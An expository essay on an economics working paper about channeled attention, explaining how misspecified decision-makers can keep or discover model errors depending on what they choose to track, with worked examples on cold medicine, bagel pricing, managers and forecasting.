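# How uncertainty about the best action leads an agent to discover errors in its model

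## What the agent looks at, and when it can notice an error

In decision theory, an agent's model is the set of states of the world it considers possible, with a probability for each. A state determines the odds of the things the agent cares about, such as how often a medicine works or how many customers will buy at a given price. Economists usually assume that the true state is in the set. Under mild conditions, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule on rich enough data will then come to believe the truth. A model is misspecified if it gives the true state zero probability. Bayes' rule cannot correct this, because it multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the data, which leaves a probability of zero at zero.

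Behavioural economists use misspecified models to describe many familiar mistakes, such as a gambler's belief that a run of reds makes black more likely. The standard objection to such models is that people ought to notice their mistakes, since the gambler will repeatedly see longer runs than she expected. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2018) replies that whether she notices depends on what she keeps track of, and that she uses the same mistaken model to choose what to track.

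An agent that is unsure which action is best has a reason to collect data that would settle the question. Those data may then fit none of the states in its model. This is incidental learning, which means discovering that one's model is wrong from data gathered for another purpose. An agent that is just as wrong but certain of the best action sees no use for the same data, so it can keep its error forever even when the data are available.

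An agent is certain of something, or holds a dogmatic belief in it, when it gives it probability one, so that no data can change the belief from within the model. The agent need not feel strongly about it. Someone who has never wondered whether colds clear up quickly by themselves may hold a dogmatic belief about this just because the alternative never came to mind. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in the revised *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, admit that giving the truth a probability of exactly zero looks like a knife-edge assumption, since an agent that gave it even a tiny probability would find it in the long run. They defend the assumption by arguing that people really do neglect some possibilities completely. They also pair it with an equally extreme assumption in the other direction, that the agent attends to everything it thinks might ever prove useful.

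### What data are worth to an agent that may be wrong

The running example in both versions of the paper is a patient deciding whether to treat her colds. The numbers below are illustrative. At each cold, the patient either takes a medicine, which costs 1, or goes without. A quick recovery is worth 5 to her, so the medicine is worth taking if it raises the chance of a quick recovery by more than 0.2. In fact, a cold clears up quickly with probability 0.5 whether or not she takes the medicine, so she would do best never to buy it.

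She also has an acquaintance who makes the opposite choice at every cold, so each round she can look at one treated recovery and one untreated recovery, whatever she chooses. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues add the acquaintance to rule out lack of data as an explanation for her mistake. Without him, a patient who always bought the medicine would never see an untreated cold. Because she has access to all the data she needs, only inattention can explain her mistake. (Data that the agent sees only if it takes a particular action are a separate obstacle.)

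Suppose she is certain that untreated colds clear up quickly with probability 0.2. For treated colds, she thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. Her model therefore has two states, neither of which is true.

Is it worth her while to keep track of how the colds go? The usual measure is the value of information:

E[ max over x of E(u | data) ] − max over x of E(u)

Here x is the action and u is the payoff. The first term is the payoff the agent expects if it sees the data and then picks the action that looks best, averaged over all the data it might see. The second term is the payoff it expects if it picks an action without seeing the data. The difference is what the agent expects to gain by looking first. The agent computes these expectations from its own model, so the difference is the perceived value of information, which can be far from the data's actual value to the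 agent.

By her model, going without the medicine is worth 5 × 0.2 = 1 per cold. Taking it is worth 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 in one state and 5 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 in the other, which also averages 1. If she has to choose now, she expects 1 either way. If she could learn the state first, she would go without the medicine in the first state and take it in the second, for an average of 1.25. Knowing how treated colds go is therefore worth 0.25 on every later cold, so she watches them carefully.

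In both of her states, the chance of a quick recovery without the medicine is 0.2, so observing untreated colds would not change how likely she thinks each state is. Her best action would stay the same, and the perceived value of looking at untreated colds is therefore exactly zero. The true value is large, because a proper count of untreated colds would save her the price of the medicine for the rest of her life.

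The value is also zero in a second, more general case, when one action, x*, is best in every state the model allows. Data can only shift probability among those states. Since x* does at least as well as any other action in each state, it also does at least as well on any weighted average of them, so the agent will choose x* whatever the data turn out to be. The first term of the formula is then the expected payoff of x*, averaged over the possible data. This equals the expected payoff of x* before any data arrive, which is the second term, so the difference is zero.

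So ignorance alone gives an agent no reason to look. Suppose a patient knows that treated colds clear up quickly half the time, but is unsure whether the untreated rate is 0.1 or 0.2. The medicine seems to add either 0.4 or 0.3, both above the break-even of 0.2, so she buys it either way and has no use for a count. If her two candidates were instead 0.2 and 0.4, the apparent gain would be 0.3 or 0.1, one on each side of break-even. If she gave them equal odds, the value of knowing would be 0.25 per cold. With these candidates, she has uncertainty about the best action, meaning that her model allows states in which different actions would be best.

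### From scarce attention to misdirected attention

Rational inattention, an earlier economic theory of attention, differs from this one in the prior belief. It grew out of *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), which supposes that a person's actions can depend on what she observes only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity, a limit on how much information can pass through in a given time. In the standard version, set out in *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), the agent chooses what kind of signal to receive about the state and then acts on it. It chooses the signal that maximises expected payoff minus a cost, which is usually proportional to the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty. An agent that does this well never chooses to receive two different signals that lead to the same action, because telling them apart would take effort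 without changing what it does. For example, an employer who will hire an applicant either way has no reason to find out whether he is good or very good.

These models already contain half of the mechanism, since their agents ignore information that would not change their choice. But the agents start from a correct prior, so even when they are ignorant of many things, their guesses about which of those things are worth knowing are right on average. As Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out in the 2018 version, a person who is wrong about the world is likely to misjudge the value of information too. She may ignore data that would help her and study useless data.

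Schwartzstein (2014), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, had taken the first step in this direction. His agent makes forecasts from freely available information, but attends to a piece of it only if he currently believes it to be predictive, and he cannot later recall what he didn't attend to. Schwartzstein (2009), a draft of the same paper, gives the example of a student trying to predict whether people will be friendly in conversation. Everybody is friendly at play and nobody is friendly at work, whether or not they are professors. The student always notices whether someone is a professor, but he doesn't notice the setting because he doesn't think it matters. He meets professors mostly at work: 25% of his conversations are with professors at work, 10% with professors at play, 25% with other people at work, and 40% with other people at play. He ends up expecting friendliness from 29%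 of professors (10 out of 35) and 62% of other people (40 out of 65), and concludes that professors are unfriendly people.

The student registers the setting only if the probability he gives to its being relevant is above a threshold that represents how busy he is. If he starts below the threshold, he collects no data on the setting, so his belief about it never changes and he stays below. Schwartzstein proves that with a constant threshold the agent always ends up either registering the variable forever or ignoring it forever, and that ignoring it becomes more likely as the probability he initially gives to its being relevant shrinks towards zero.

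This student gives the truth some probability but is too busy to investigate it. The agent in Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein's paper is certain of its mistaken model. Its attention is practically free, but it ignores data because it believes they are worthless. Schwartzstein's agent either notices the setting or doesn't, whereas this one can notice part of a variable. For example, a manager can notice how often an employee succeeds without noticing whether he is improving. The paper is still a working paper. Gagnon-Bartsch's website lists it as under revision for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and the latest version on Rabin's *Working Papers* page is from August 2023.

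### How much attention is enough

Formally, a history is everything the agent could have observed so far. What the agent notices determines how histories are grouped. Two histories that differ only in something the agent ignores belong to the same group, and the agent knows only which group its history is in. An attentional strategy consists of a rule for grouping histories and a rule for what to do in each group.

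Such a strategy is sufficient if the agent, judging by its own model, expects to do no worse with it than with any other. When each period's payoff depends only on that period's action and outcome, this comes down to a condition on every history that the model considers possible:

max over x of E(u | what the agent notices) = max over x of E(u | the full history)

A sufficient attentional strategy is a rule for what to notice that the agent expects, based on its model, to work as well as noticing everything. In the previous formula, anything the rule leaves out has a perceived value of zero. Such a rule lets the patient who is certain ignore untreated colds, but not treated ones.

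An agent with a sufficient strategy may still notice useless things. Most of the results therefore concern minimal strategies, which are sufficient strategies that the agent could not make any coarser without expecting to do worse. There can be several of these. If a patient thinks that all doctors give the same advice, listening only to the first is minimal, and so is listening only to the second. If the doctors actually disagree, her long-run beliefs will depend on which one she listens to, a choice she thought didn't matter.

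In this framework, "noticing" usually means keeping a tally. The patient sees that this week's cold cleared up without treatment, and would say so if somebody asked her that evening. But she doesn't know how often colds go away on their own, because she has no use for the frequency. The claim is that people fail to add up the events they see, which is much easier to believe than that they don't see them.

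Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also prove that an agent with a minimal strategy never notices an event that is impossible under its model. Suppose the patient thinks that untreated colds never clear up quickly, so that her probability of a quick recovery without the medicine is 0 instead of 0.2. One such recovery would refute her model. But she expects no benefit from separating impossible events from possible ones, so a minimal strategy ignores that distinction. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a "perhaps implausible ability to ignore data". People cannot help noticing some events, and the theory does not predict which ones unless the modeller adds an assumption.

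### When the noticed data count against the model

Suppose now that the agent has been noticing things for a long time. When should it conclude that its model is wrong?

It can't be when it sees something very improbable, because improbable things happen constantly. Any particular sequence of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of one in 2 to the power of 1,000, and nobody gives up on the coin for that reason. A thousand heads in a row is different, although it is exactly as improbable, because there is an obvious alternative under which it would be likely. The test therefore has to compare two models. Take the probability of everything the agent has noticed up to time t, first under its own model and then under an alternative, and divide:

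P(noticed data | agent's model) / P(noticed data | alternative)

If this ratio goes to zero as t grows, the agent's model is attentionally unstable. (In the exact definition, the ratio's limit inferior is zero with positive probability.) Otherwise the model is attentionally stable, and the error survives because the data the agent notices never become vastly less likely under its model than under the alternative. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call the alternative the "light-bulb" model and usually assume it is true.

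One way to think about this, from the 2018 version, is to suppose that the agent assigns a tiny probability, say 0.0001, to the alternative being right, and updates it on the data it has noticed. The agent's old model is unstable if that probability eventually approaches 1. The agent must still use only its old model to decide what to look at, and it compares the two models only afterwards, in some moment of doubt.

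That moment of doubt is the least explained part of the theory. By assumption, the agent's model excludes the true state, and the framework doesn't describe what leads the agent to consider it. The test establishes whether the agent already has the evidence to show that its model is wrong, but not whether the agent will think of the right alternative or which model it will adopt instead.

How fast the evidence piles up depends on a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average rate, per observation, at which data count against a wrong distribution compared with the true one:

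D = sum over outcomes y of P(y | true) × log[ P(y | true) / P(y | wrong) ]

The term in square brackets is how many times more likely the outcome is under the true distribution than under the wrong one. Its logarithm is positive for outcomes that are more likely under the true distribution and negative for those that are less likely. The average of this logarithm, weighted by the true probabilities, is D, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. After n independent observations, the data are typically about e^(nD) times more likely under the true distribution than under the wrong one.

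For untreated colds, the true chance of a quick recovery is 0.5. With natural logarithms, D for a belief of 0.2 is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8), or about 0.223. For a belief of 0.4, it is only about 0.020. The second belief's error is a third as large (0.1 instead of 0.3), but discrediting it takes roughly eleven times as many observations. If the belief were zero, D would be infinite, and a single quick recovery would discredit it.

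If the agent notices all the data and the environment is stable with plenty of feedback, a wrong model survives only if one of its states predicts the data exactly as the true state does. Such a model does the agent no harm in the long run, so the agent eventually discovers every harmful error. With selective attention, the same condition applies, but only to the data the agent notices.

### Two patients with the same colds

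The patient who is certain of 0.2 tracks treated colds and finds that half of them clear up quickly. This matches one of her two states exactly, so the divergence on the data she notices is zero. The ratio in the test settles at one half, the probability she gave that state at the start, and never gets near zero, so her error is attentionally stable.

She believes the medicine raises the chance of a quick recovery from 0.2 to 0.5. This gain of 0.3 is above the break-even of 0.2, so she buys the medicine for every cold from then on. She thinks she gains 0.5 on each cold, but she actually loses 1. Her estimate for treated colds is correct, but her baseline for untreated colds is too low, so she credits the medicine with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

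If she had also counted 100 untreated colds and found 50 quick recoveries, that result would have been about five billion times more likely under the truth than under her belief. She could have gotten this information at any time from people she knew.

This patient isn't dogmatic about everything. She started out unsure whether to buy the medicine, collected data, and drew the right inference from them. Her uncertainty about the best action led her to collect data, but on colds that didn't show her error. An agent can discover an error only if the error shows in the data it wants.

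The second patient is unsure whether the untreated rate is 0.2 or 0.4. Her model is misspecified too, since the true rate, 0.5, is not on her list. But once she knows that treated colds clear up quickly half the time, she should buy if the untreated rate is 0.2 and not if it is 0.4, so she has to count untreated colds. The share that clear up quickly approaches 0.5, which fits neither rate. The table shows how the evidence develops if exactly half of her untreated colds clear up quickly.

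| Untreated colds counted | Odds the data give for 0.4 over 0.2 | Odds the data give for 0.5 over 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 58 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | over 600 million to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 500 | astronomical | 27,000 to 1 |

The middle column shows what she is looking for. After 20 colds she is fairly sure that the rate is 0.4, and she correctly stops buying the medicine. At that point she has almost no evidence that her model is wrong. The evidence becomes overwhelming only after hundreds more colds, which is more than most people will have in a lifetime, though fewer than they could hear about. In the 2018 version, the patient also learns from the news and word of mouth.

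In the theory, she would go on counting for that long, because attention takes almost no effort and there is always some small chance that the rate is 0.2 after all. A real patient would probably quit once the decision seemed settled, so she would choose the right action but still have the wrong model. The theory is therefore more trustworthy when it predicts that an error will survive than when it predicts that the error will be discovered. An error that survives when attention takes almost no effort will also survive when it takes a lot, so Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues rightly call their predictions of failure conservative. Their predictions of discovery are optimistic, because an agent who finds attention harder may stop before she notices the error.

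Whether an agent notices an error also depends on how its memory works. The second patient must keep a running count only if she can't later recover what she fails to notice now. If she has a diary that records every cold, she can consult it at each new cold just to learn whether to buy. Before long the answer is always no, which is what she would expect if the rate were 0.4. Strictly by the definition, she needs to notice only that answer, so her model survives. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues make the same point with a manager who underestimates an employee and gives him important tasks only if he thinks the employee succeeds more than half the time. If the manager can consult the full record at any time, he needs to ask only which task to assign today, and he may never see how good the employee is. If he has to rely on his own memory, he must keep track of the actual success rate, and he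 will discover that his estimate was too low.

The 2018 version assumes throughout its main text that the agent can't recover data it ignored. The 2023 version assumes free access to past data and covers the loss of unnoticed data in an appendix. The second patient's discovery requires the 2018 assumption, while the first patient's error is stable under both.

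## Why an unsure agent finds the error and a certain one does not

The patient whose counts could expose her error had doubts, but her guesses about untreated colds were also closer to the truth than the other patient's. A fairer comparison takes two agents who make exactly the same mistake and gives one of them an extra piece of true information. The central result of the 2023 paper is that the better-informed agent may be the one who never discovers the mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues illustrate this with a bagel seller, inspired by a real one whose sales records the economist Steven Levitt studied.

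### Two sellers with the same mistake

The seller charges either 1 or 2 per bagel and wants as much revenue as possible. She believes demand is either low or high, depending on how much competition there is. The table gives illustrative figures for the share of customers who buy at each price and the revenue per customer.

| | Buy at price 1 | Buy at price 2 | Revenue at price 1 | Revenue at price 2 |
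| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her model, low demand | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Her model, high demand | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Demand is actually low. The seller knows how many customers would buy at price 1 when demand is low, but she thinks only 20% would pay 2, when in fact 40% would. Under her model, she should charge 1 if demand is low and 2 if it is high, but the best price is 2 even though demand is low.

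A rival stall serves the same kind of customer and charges whichever price the seller doesn't. So, like the patient with her acquaintance, she can watch one customer decide at each price, whatever she charges herself. These two decisions form a pair of observations.

Suppose she knows from the start that demand is low. She charges 1 and sells to 60% of her customers, as she expected, so her takings never look odd. But she earns 0.6 per customer when she could earn 0.8, a quarter less. Sales at the rival stall would reveal this, but under her model they are irrelevant to her decisions.

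Now suppose she doesn't know whether demand is low or high, and gives them equal odds. The two states call for different prices, so she has a reason to count sales at both stalls. The evidence against each state, per pair, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence at price 1 plus the divergence at price 2:

Low: 0 + [0.4 × log(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.8)] = 0.105

High: [0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2)] + [0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5)] = 0.125

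Low demand fits slightly better than high demand, so in the long run she will correctly favour it. But neither state fits well. After 100 pairs, the sales she has seen are typically about 35,000 times less likely under her version of low demand than under the truth, and about 260,000 times less likely under her version of high demand.

The same 100 pairs do little to settle whether demand is low or high. They typically favour low demand by only 7 or 8 to 1, and about four times in ten they will favour high demand by chance. The seller therefore has overwhelming evidence that her model is wrong while she is still undecided between its two states. The patient who counted untreated colds, by contrast, knew what to do long before her error showed, so she might well have stopped counting too soon to find it. The seller is less likely to stop too soon, because she stays undecided for so long.

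### The general result

Proposition 3 of the paper compares a broad model with a narrower one that leaves out a set of its states, R. For the seller, the broad model contains low and high demand, the narrower one contains only low demand, and R is high demand.

Part 1 covers the case in which an agent with the broad model would have come to reject R anyway, meaning that the probability she gives to R goes to zero as she notices more. In that case, if the broad model can survive, so can the narrower one. The reverse is not generally true, since the seller's narrower model survives but her broad model does not if she counts sales at both prices.

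The main step of the proof is an application of Bayes' rule. Let n be everything the agent has noticed up to time t. Let r(0) be the probability that the broad model gives to R at the start, and r(t) the probability it gives to R after n. Then

P(n | narrower) = P(n | broad) × (1 − r(t)) / (1 − r(0))

Dividing both sides by P(n | truth) turns them into the ratios that decide whether each model is stable. If r(t) goes to zero, the multiplier on the right approaches 1/(1 − r(0)), which is at least 1. So if the broad model's ratio stays away from zero, the narrower model's ratio does too. (The formula assumes that leaving out R doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining states. Since there are finitely many states, different odds would change the result only by a bounded factor.)

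This shows that ruling out R does not worsen the model's fit. It doesn't yet explain why the extra knowledge keeps an error from being discovered, because the formula compares the two models on the same noticed data. If the informed seller had the unsure seller's counts, she would have the same overwhelming evidence against her model. But her extra knowledge removes her reason to count. With only one state left, she sees nothing to learn from the data, so a rule that ignores all of it is sufficient. Her n is then empty and can't provide evidence against any model.

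In one step of their proof, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assert, without showing it, that the rule for noticing stays sufficient when the narrower model replaces the broad one. This is true for the informed seller, because every rule is sufficient when only one state is left, but it can fail in other cases. Suppose the broad model also includes a boom, with a starting probability of 90%, in which price 2 is far better than price 1. The seller would charge the first few customers 2 whatever she saw, so she could ignore their decisions. If she then learned that there was no boom, she would be unsure whether demand was low or high. Those first decisions would now matter to her, so her old rule would no longer be sufficient. Some other rule might still keep her from noticing her error under the narrower model, but the proof doesn't show that one always exists.

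Part 2 of the proposition covers an agent who would have come to accept some state in R. If she would have become sure of R, r(t) goes to one and the multiplier in the formula goes to zero. A model that fitted the noticed data can then stop fitting them, because the states that explained the data are gone. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues mention a seller whose belief that demand may fluctuate lets her explain sales that would otherwise look wrong.

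A clerk's only task is to report the running totals of sales at each price, and his employer pays him for accuracy. He thinks demand may be low, high or erratic. In the erratic state, 60% of customers buy at price 1, while the share who buy at price 2 is 10% on quiet days and 70% on busy ones. Quiet and busy days are equally common, so the share at price 2 averages 40%. The totals fit this state, so he doesn't notice that his model is false. If his employer then truthfully tells him that demand is the same every day, he rules out the erratic state, but the totals fit neither low nor high demand. He discovers his error because he still has to report the totals.

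Learning a true fact can keep an agent from discovering an error in her model if the fact confirms what she would have concluded anyway. If the fact contradicts that conclusion, it can help her find the error. The first effect is more surprising, and it has some experimental support from a study in which people learned more from feedback when the experimenters withheld some of the facts.

### A shortcut past the evidence

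The unsure seller discovered her error because she counted sales at both prices. But she doesn't have to count them if she has free access to past data, as the 2023 version assumes. Like the patient with the diary, she can check the records each morning only to find out which price is best that day, and notice nothing else.

By Proposition 2, this is always sufficient. To see why, group together all histories that make the same set of actions optimal, and let the agent notice only which group her history is in. She then always takes an action that is optimal given the full history, so she expects to lose nothing. The rule is also minimal. Making it coarser would mean merging two groups with different optimal actions, and she would then sometimes choose wrongly. (The proof overlooks ties. A group in which only price 1 is optimal can safely merge with a group in which both prices are equally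 good.)

An error can therefore survive if today's best action, taken alone, never becomes vastly less likely under the agent's model than under the truth. The unsure seller's error easily meets this condition. She gives low and high demand equal odds, so every morning, however long she has been in business, her model gives "charge 1" and "charge 2" a probability of about one half each. In truth, "charge 1" comes up about 60% of the time after 100 pairs and almost always after many thousands. The ratio of the model's probability of "charge 1" to the true probability falls towards one half and stops there. She ends up charging the wrong price for good, like the informed seller, and sees nothing surprising.

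This contradicts Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' own explanation of the example. They write that the unsure seller's model is unstable because she will carefully track sales at both prices to find the better one, but their Proposition 2 implies that she doesn't need to. An agent who is unsure which action is best has a reason to use the data, but she can use them without ever seeing how often any outcome occurs.

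The seller would get a hint if she remembered her own past prices. With these numbers, the best price changes about thirty times on average before she settles on price 1 for good, but her model predicts only one or two changes. A real seller who had changed her mind thirty times might begin to question her model. Strictly speaking, her error would still be stable, because the changes eventually stop and the evidence from them stops growing.

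The theory gives a similar result when applied to *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), which studies people who commit the gambler's fallacy in problems where they must decide when to stop. These people are learning about the quality of the draws, but under their model they don't need to track the second draw's results separately for each value of the first. Those separate records would show them that the first draw doesn't influence the second.

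### Rewards for exact figures

An agent that is certain of today's best action can still discover its error if it needs to know something more detailed than that action. In the paper, the bagel seller also wants to report her cumulative profits accurately, for example to the tax authorities. Tracking those profits would expose a mistake about sales at the price she charges, because they would drift away from what she expected.

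With the numbers used here, however, exact reporting wouldn't help the unsure seller in the long run. Her mistake is about price 2, but she ends up charging 1, and her takings then average 0.6 per customer, as her model predicts for low demand. Exact reporting can expose her error only if she reports something the error affects, so a lender would help her greatly by asking for exact sales figures at both prices.

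Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give a similar example from finance. A company's earnings follow a random walk, so past changes don't predict future ones. An analyst wrongly believes that earnings alternate between a regime in which changes tend to reverse and one in which they tend to continue. If she only has to recommend buying or selling the shares, she can notice each day which recommendation is right, and her error can persist. If she also has to forecast earnings exactly, she must keep track of how likely each regime is, which depends on the detailed pattern of past changes.

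Any rule for what to notice that is sufficient for the forecaster is provably also sufficient for the analyst who only recommends, but not the other way round. So if the forecaster's error can survive, the other analyst's can too. It is only a conjecture that the forecaster must discover her error.

The effect of the memory assumption is easiest to see in their example of a gym membership, because the 2018 and 2023 versions reach different results for nearly the same person. Each day she decides whether to go to the gym. A visit has a later benefit b and an immediate cost in effort, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and some maximum C, where C is larger than b. On a normal day she goes if the effort is less than b. On a day when she is tempted to put off effort, she multiplies the future benefit by a factor β below 1, so she goes only if the effort is less than βb. If she is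 tempted on a share q of days, a membership lasting T days is worth

T × b²/(2C) × [(1 − q) + qβ(2 − β)]

For example, let T be 30, b be 10, C be 20 and β be 0.5. The membership is then worth 75 to someone who is never tempted and about 56 to someone who is tempted every day. At a price of 60, it is worth buying if she is tempted on fewer than 80% of days. Suppose she is in fact tempted every day, but her model allows only two possibilities, 50% of days or 90%. She is unsure whether to buy, because the membership is worth the price at 50% but not at 90%.

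In 2018, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues concluded that this kind of doubt is enough. She has to track how often she is tempted, and the record will fit neither of her guesses. Even if she were tempted on 90% of days, the chance of being tempted on 100 days in a row would be about 1 in 38,000. The 2023 version also requires that she need to know exactly how much a membership is worth to her, perhaps because she is choosing from a menu of memberships with different classes and opening hours. Otherwise she needs to know only whether to buy, and she already half expected the answer "don't buy".

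### A memory that loses what goes unnoticed

In the 2018 version, the assumption that ignored data are lost is called memory consistency. If the agent fails to distinguish two histories today, she cannot distinguish them later unless different events follow them.

An agent who is unsure of the best action needs to remember more than what it is today, because he cannot always work out tomorrow's from that alone. The manager gives an employee important work only if he expects the employee to succeed more than half the time. In one variant from 2018, he believes that the employee succeeds at either 25% or 75% of his jobs, when the true rate is 50%. If he thinks these equally likely at first, he should assign important work whenever the employee has more successes than failures. After ten jobs, an employee with six successes and an employee with ten both qualify. If each then fails four more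 jobs, the first has six successes and eight failures and no longer qualifies, while the second has ten successes and four failures and still does. A manager who remembered only that both qualified after ten jobs couldn't work out which one still did.

So he has to keep a running count in his head. After 100 jobs with 50 successes, the record is more than a million times less likely under either of his guesses than under the truth.

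The unsure seller is in the same position. To know how tomorrow's sales should affect her price, she has to remember how strongly the sales so far favour low demand over high. She can keep this as a single number, the logarithm of the odds of low demand against high. Under her model, this number should grow on average by 0.297 per pair if demand is low and fall by 0.315 if demand is high. It actually grows by only 0.020 per pair on average, the difference between the two divergences calculated above.

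After 100 pairs, she therefore expects to be at about 30 or about −31. She is actually more likely to be near 2, give or take 8. A value of 2 would be nearly four standard deviations from what she would expect if demand were low, and more than four from what she would expect if it were high. She can notice this without a precise memory, because she is still wavering when, under her model, she should have been practically certain long ago.

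So a worse memory makes discovery more likely, but only if the agent is realistic about it. If she wrongly thought she could recall every sale later, she would see no need to count now and would end up with neither the records nor the count.

Real sellers fall between the two assumptions. Many keep records but don't remember what is in them. The theory's prediction for such a seller depends on whether she works out the totals herself or only reads off the answer she wants.

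The manager's example also shows that being certain of the best action is sometimes harmless. Suppose important work is the better assignment at success rates of both 25% and 75%. The manager then has no reason to count, so he doesn't discover his error. But each assignment's expected payoff is a linear function of the success rate, so important work is also better at 50%, and his error doesn't lower his expected payoff. This argument doesn't apply to the informed seller, because no mixture of her two states gives the true rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Any weight on high demand would raise the rate at price 1 above 0.6.

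### Why outsiders catch mistakes

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use Proposition 3 to explain why organisations benefit from fresh eyes. An insider has a false model M. An outsider makes the same mistake but also takes seriously an alternative M′, which is false too and which the insider already knows to be false. The outsider's model is the mixture

(1 − a) × M + a × M′

where a is the probability she gives to the alternative. If M′ contained the truth, it would be no surprise that she could find it. The interesting case is the one in which she starts with nothing but extra ignorance.

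In the bagel example, the insider is the seller, who knows that demand is low. She hires a consultant who shares all her false beliefs about customers but doesn't know the local market. The consultant has to work out whether demand is low or high, so she counts sales at both prices and finds that the sales fit neither level of demand. She discovers the seller's mistake while trying to learn something the seller already knew.

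If the insider and the outsider both paid full attention, adding M′ would make no difference in the long run, since the outsider would reject it and end up with the insider's beliefs. With selective attention, a false alternative can be useful because of the work it takes to reject it.

The consultant could also take the shortcut and notice only which price to recommend. This is less likely because clients usually expect a consultant to support her recommendation with figures.

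Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues state the general result as a corollary: if the outsider's model can survive under some strategy, so can the insider's, but the converse need not hold. They say this follows immediately from Proposition 3, but that proposition requires the agent to reject the extra states based on what she actually notices, while the corollary requires only that someone paying full attention would reject them.

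An outsider's extra hypotheses help only if the data she collects can refute them. Otherwise, they may let her explain the error away. Suppose the clerk who reports running totals is an outsider, and there are twenty customers a day at each price. Anyone who studied the sales day by day would reject the erratic state, because sales at price 2 don't bunch into good and bad days. The clerk looks only at totals, so he accepts it and keeps his false model. A colleague who knows that demand is steady, and is therefore an insider, has to report the same totals, finds that they fit neither low nor high demand, and discovers the error.

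Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also suggest that playing devil's advocate can help, because making someone disprove an alternative she knows to be false may teach her that her own model is false too. This is plausible, but an insider won't do it unprompted, because under her model the exercise is a waste of time, so someone else has to insist on the proof and on seeing the figures.

### Forecasting in an unknown situation

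The same reasoning suggests that people may learn more from a harder problem. In each round of a forecasting task, a person states a number x between 0 and 1, and then an event either happens (r = 1) or doesn't (r = 0). Her payoff is −(x − r)², so she expects to do best by stating the probability she gives the event. The event's true probability depends on the situation she is in, and her belief about it is wrong in every situation.

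Suppose an agent thinks an event has probability 0.5 in situation A and 0.8 in situation B. She is in A, where the probability is actually 0.6. If she knows she is in A, she forecasts 0.5 forever and has no reason to look at the results. If she doesn't know, she has to work out which situation she is in from how often the event happens. The frequency approaches 0.6, which fits neither of her beliefs. After 500 rounds, the results are typically more than 20,000 times less likely under a probability of 0.5 than under 0.6.

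In the theory, the shortcut can't keep her from discovering her error here, because the best action is now an exact number that changes whenever her odds change. Even if she notices only the best forecast, she has in effect noticed the frequency. But the differences are tiny. After 100 rounds in which the event happened 60 times, her best forecast is 0.50006. If it had happened 50 times, as she would expect in situation A, it would be 0.50000 to five decimal places. She distinguishes these two numbers because attention is practically free in the theory. A person who rounded her forecasts to the nearest percentage point would say 50% either way and learn nothing about her mistake.

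The seller who relies on her own memory doesn't have this problem, because her evidence leaves her visibly undecided between two prices. A forecaster would be similarly undecided if the true probability were about 0.65, which is roughly midway between her two guesses in terms of divergence. It is most plausible that doubt leads to discovery when the truth is about equally far from each of the agent's hypotheses, because then the doubt lasts. When one wrong hypothesis soon beats the others, the agent can find only traces of evidence in her forecasts.

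### Seeing errors in other people

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues apply the same idea to people's tendency to notice others' mistakes before their own. In their example, Addy believes that he completes 90% of his tasks in his good hours and 10% in his bad hours, and that his good hours are in the afternoon. He is right about the timing, but he completes only 20% of his tasks in the afternoon.

Biddy is thinking of working with him. She shares his beliefs about how productive his good and bad hours are, but she doesn't know whether the good ones are in the morning or the afternoon. She works best in the afternoon, so she wants to find out, and she starts tracking when he gets things done.

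If Addy's bad hours are as he imagines them, Biddy learns quickly. For each pair of one morning task and one afternoon task, the divergence from the truth is about 1.36 for the hypothesis that his good hours are in the afternoon, and about 1.80 for the hypothesis that they are in the morning. She will therefore come to agree with him that he is an afternoon person. But after ten pairs, what she has seen is typically about 800,000 times less likely under the afternoon hypothesis than under the truth, so she realises that he gets far less done than either of them thought possible.

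Addy has at least as much data about himself as Biddy has, but he doesn't use it because he already knows the answer to her question. He is right about that answer, and knowing it keeps him from finding out how little he does. As with the seller, this depends on Biddy needing more than a yes or no. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that she has a reason to track exactly how likely his good hours are to be in the afternoon. If she only wanted to know when to schedule their meetings, she could notice the answer "afternoon" and remain as mistaken as he is.

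An obvious alternative explanation is vanity, since Addy may not want to know. The example doesn't rule out vanity but doesn't depend on it, and the two explanations lead to different predictions about people who underrate themselves. If vanity were the only cause, such people should be glad to discover their mistake. If the cause is that they think they already know their own habits, they should be as slow to discover it as Addy is, and a colleague who had to learn those habits from scratch should still notice first.

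## Which errors and which situations prevent discovery

In the examples so far, whether the agent discovered a given mistake depended on what she needed to know. Some mistakes can go undiscovered whatever she needs to know. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues identify these mistakes by varying the agent's goals while keeping how outcomes arise fixed. They assume a stationary environment, in which the agent has the same options every period, the odds of each outcome never change, and each payoff depends only on that period's action and outcome.

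In such an environment, the past matters to the agent only for what she can learn from it about the state, so whatever her goal, she needs at most the data that would shift her odds between the states in her model. She can treat two outcomes as the same if the ratio of their probabilities is the same in all of those states, since telling them apart would not change her odds. An error goes undiscovered under every goal if at least one state in her model fits the data grouped this way; otherwise, some goal will lead her to discover it. The proof uses a forecasting goal, in which the agent states a probability for every possible outcome and is penalized for inaccuracy.

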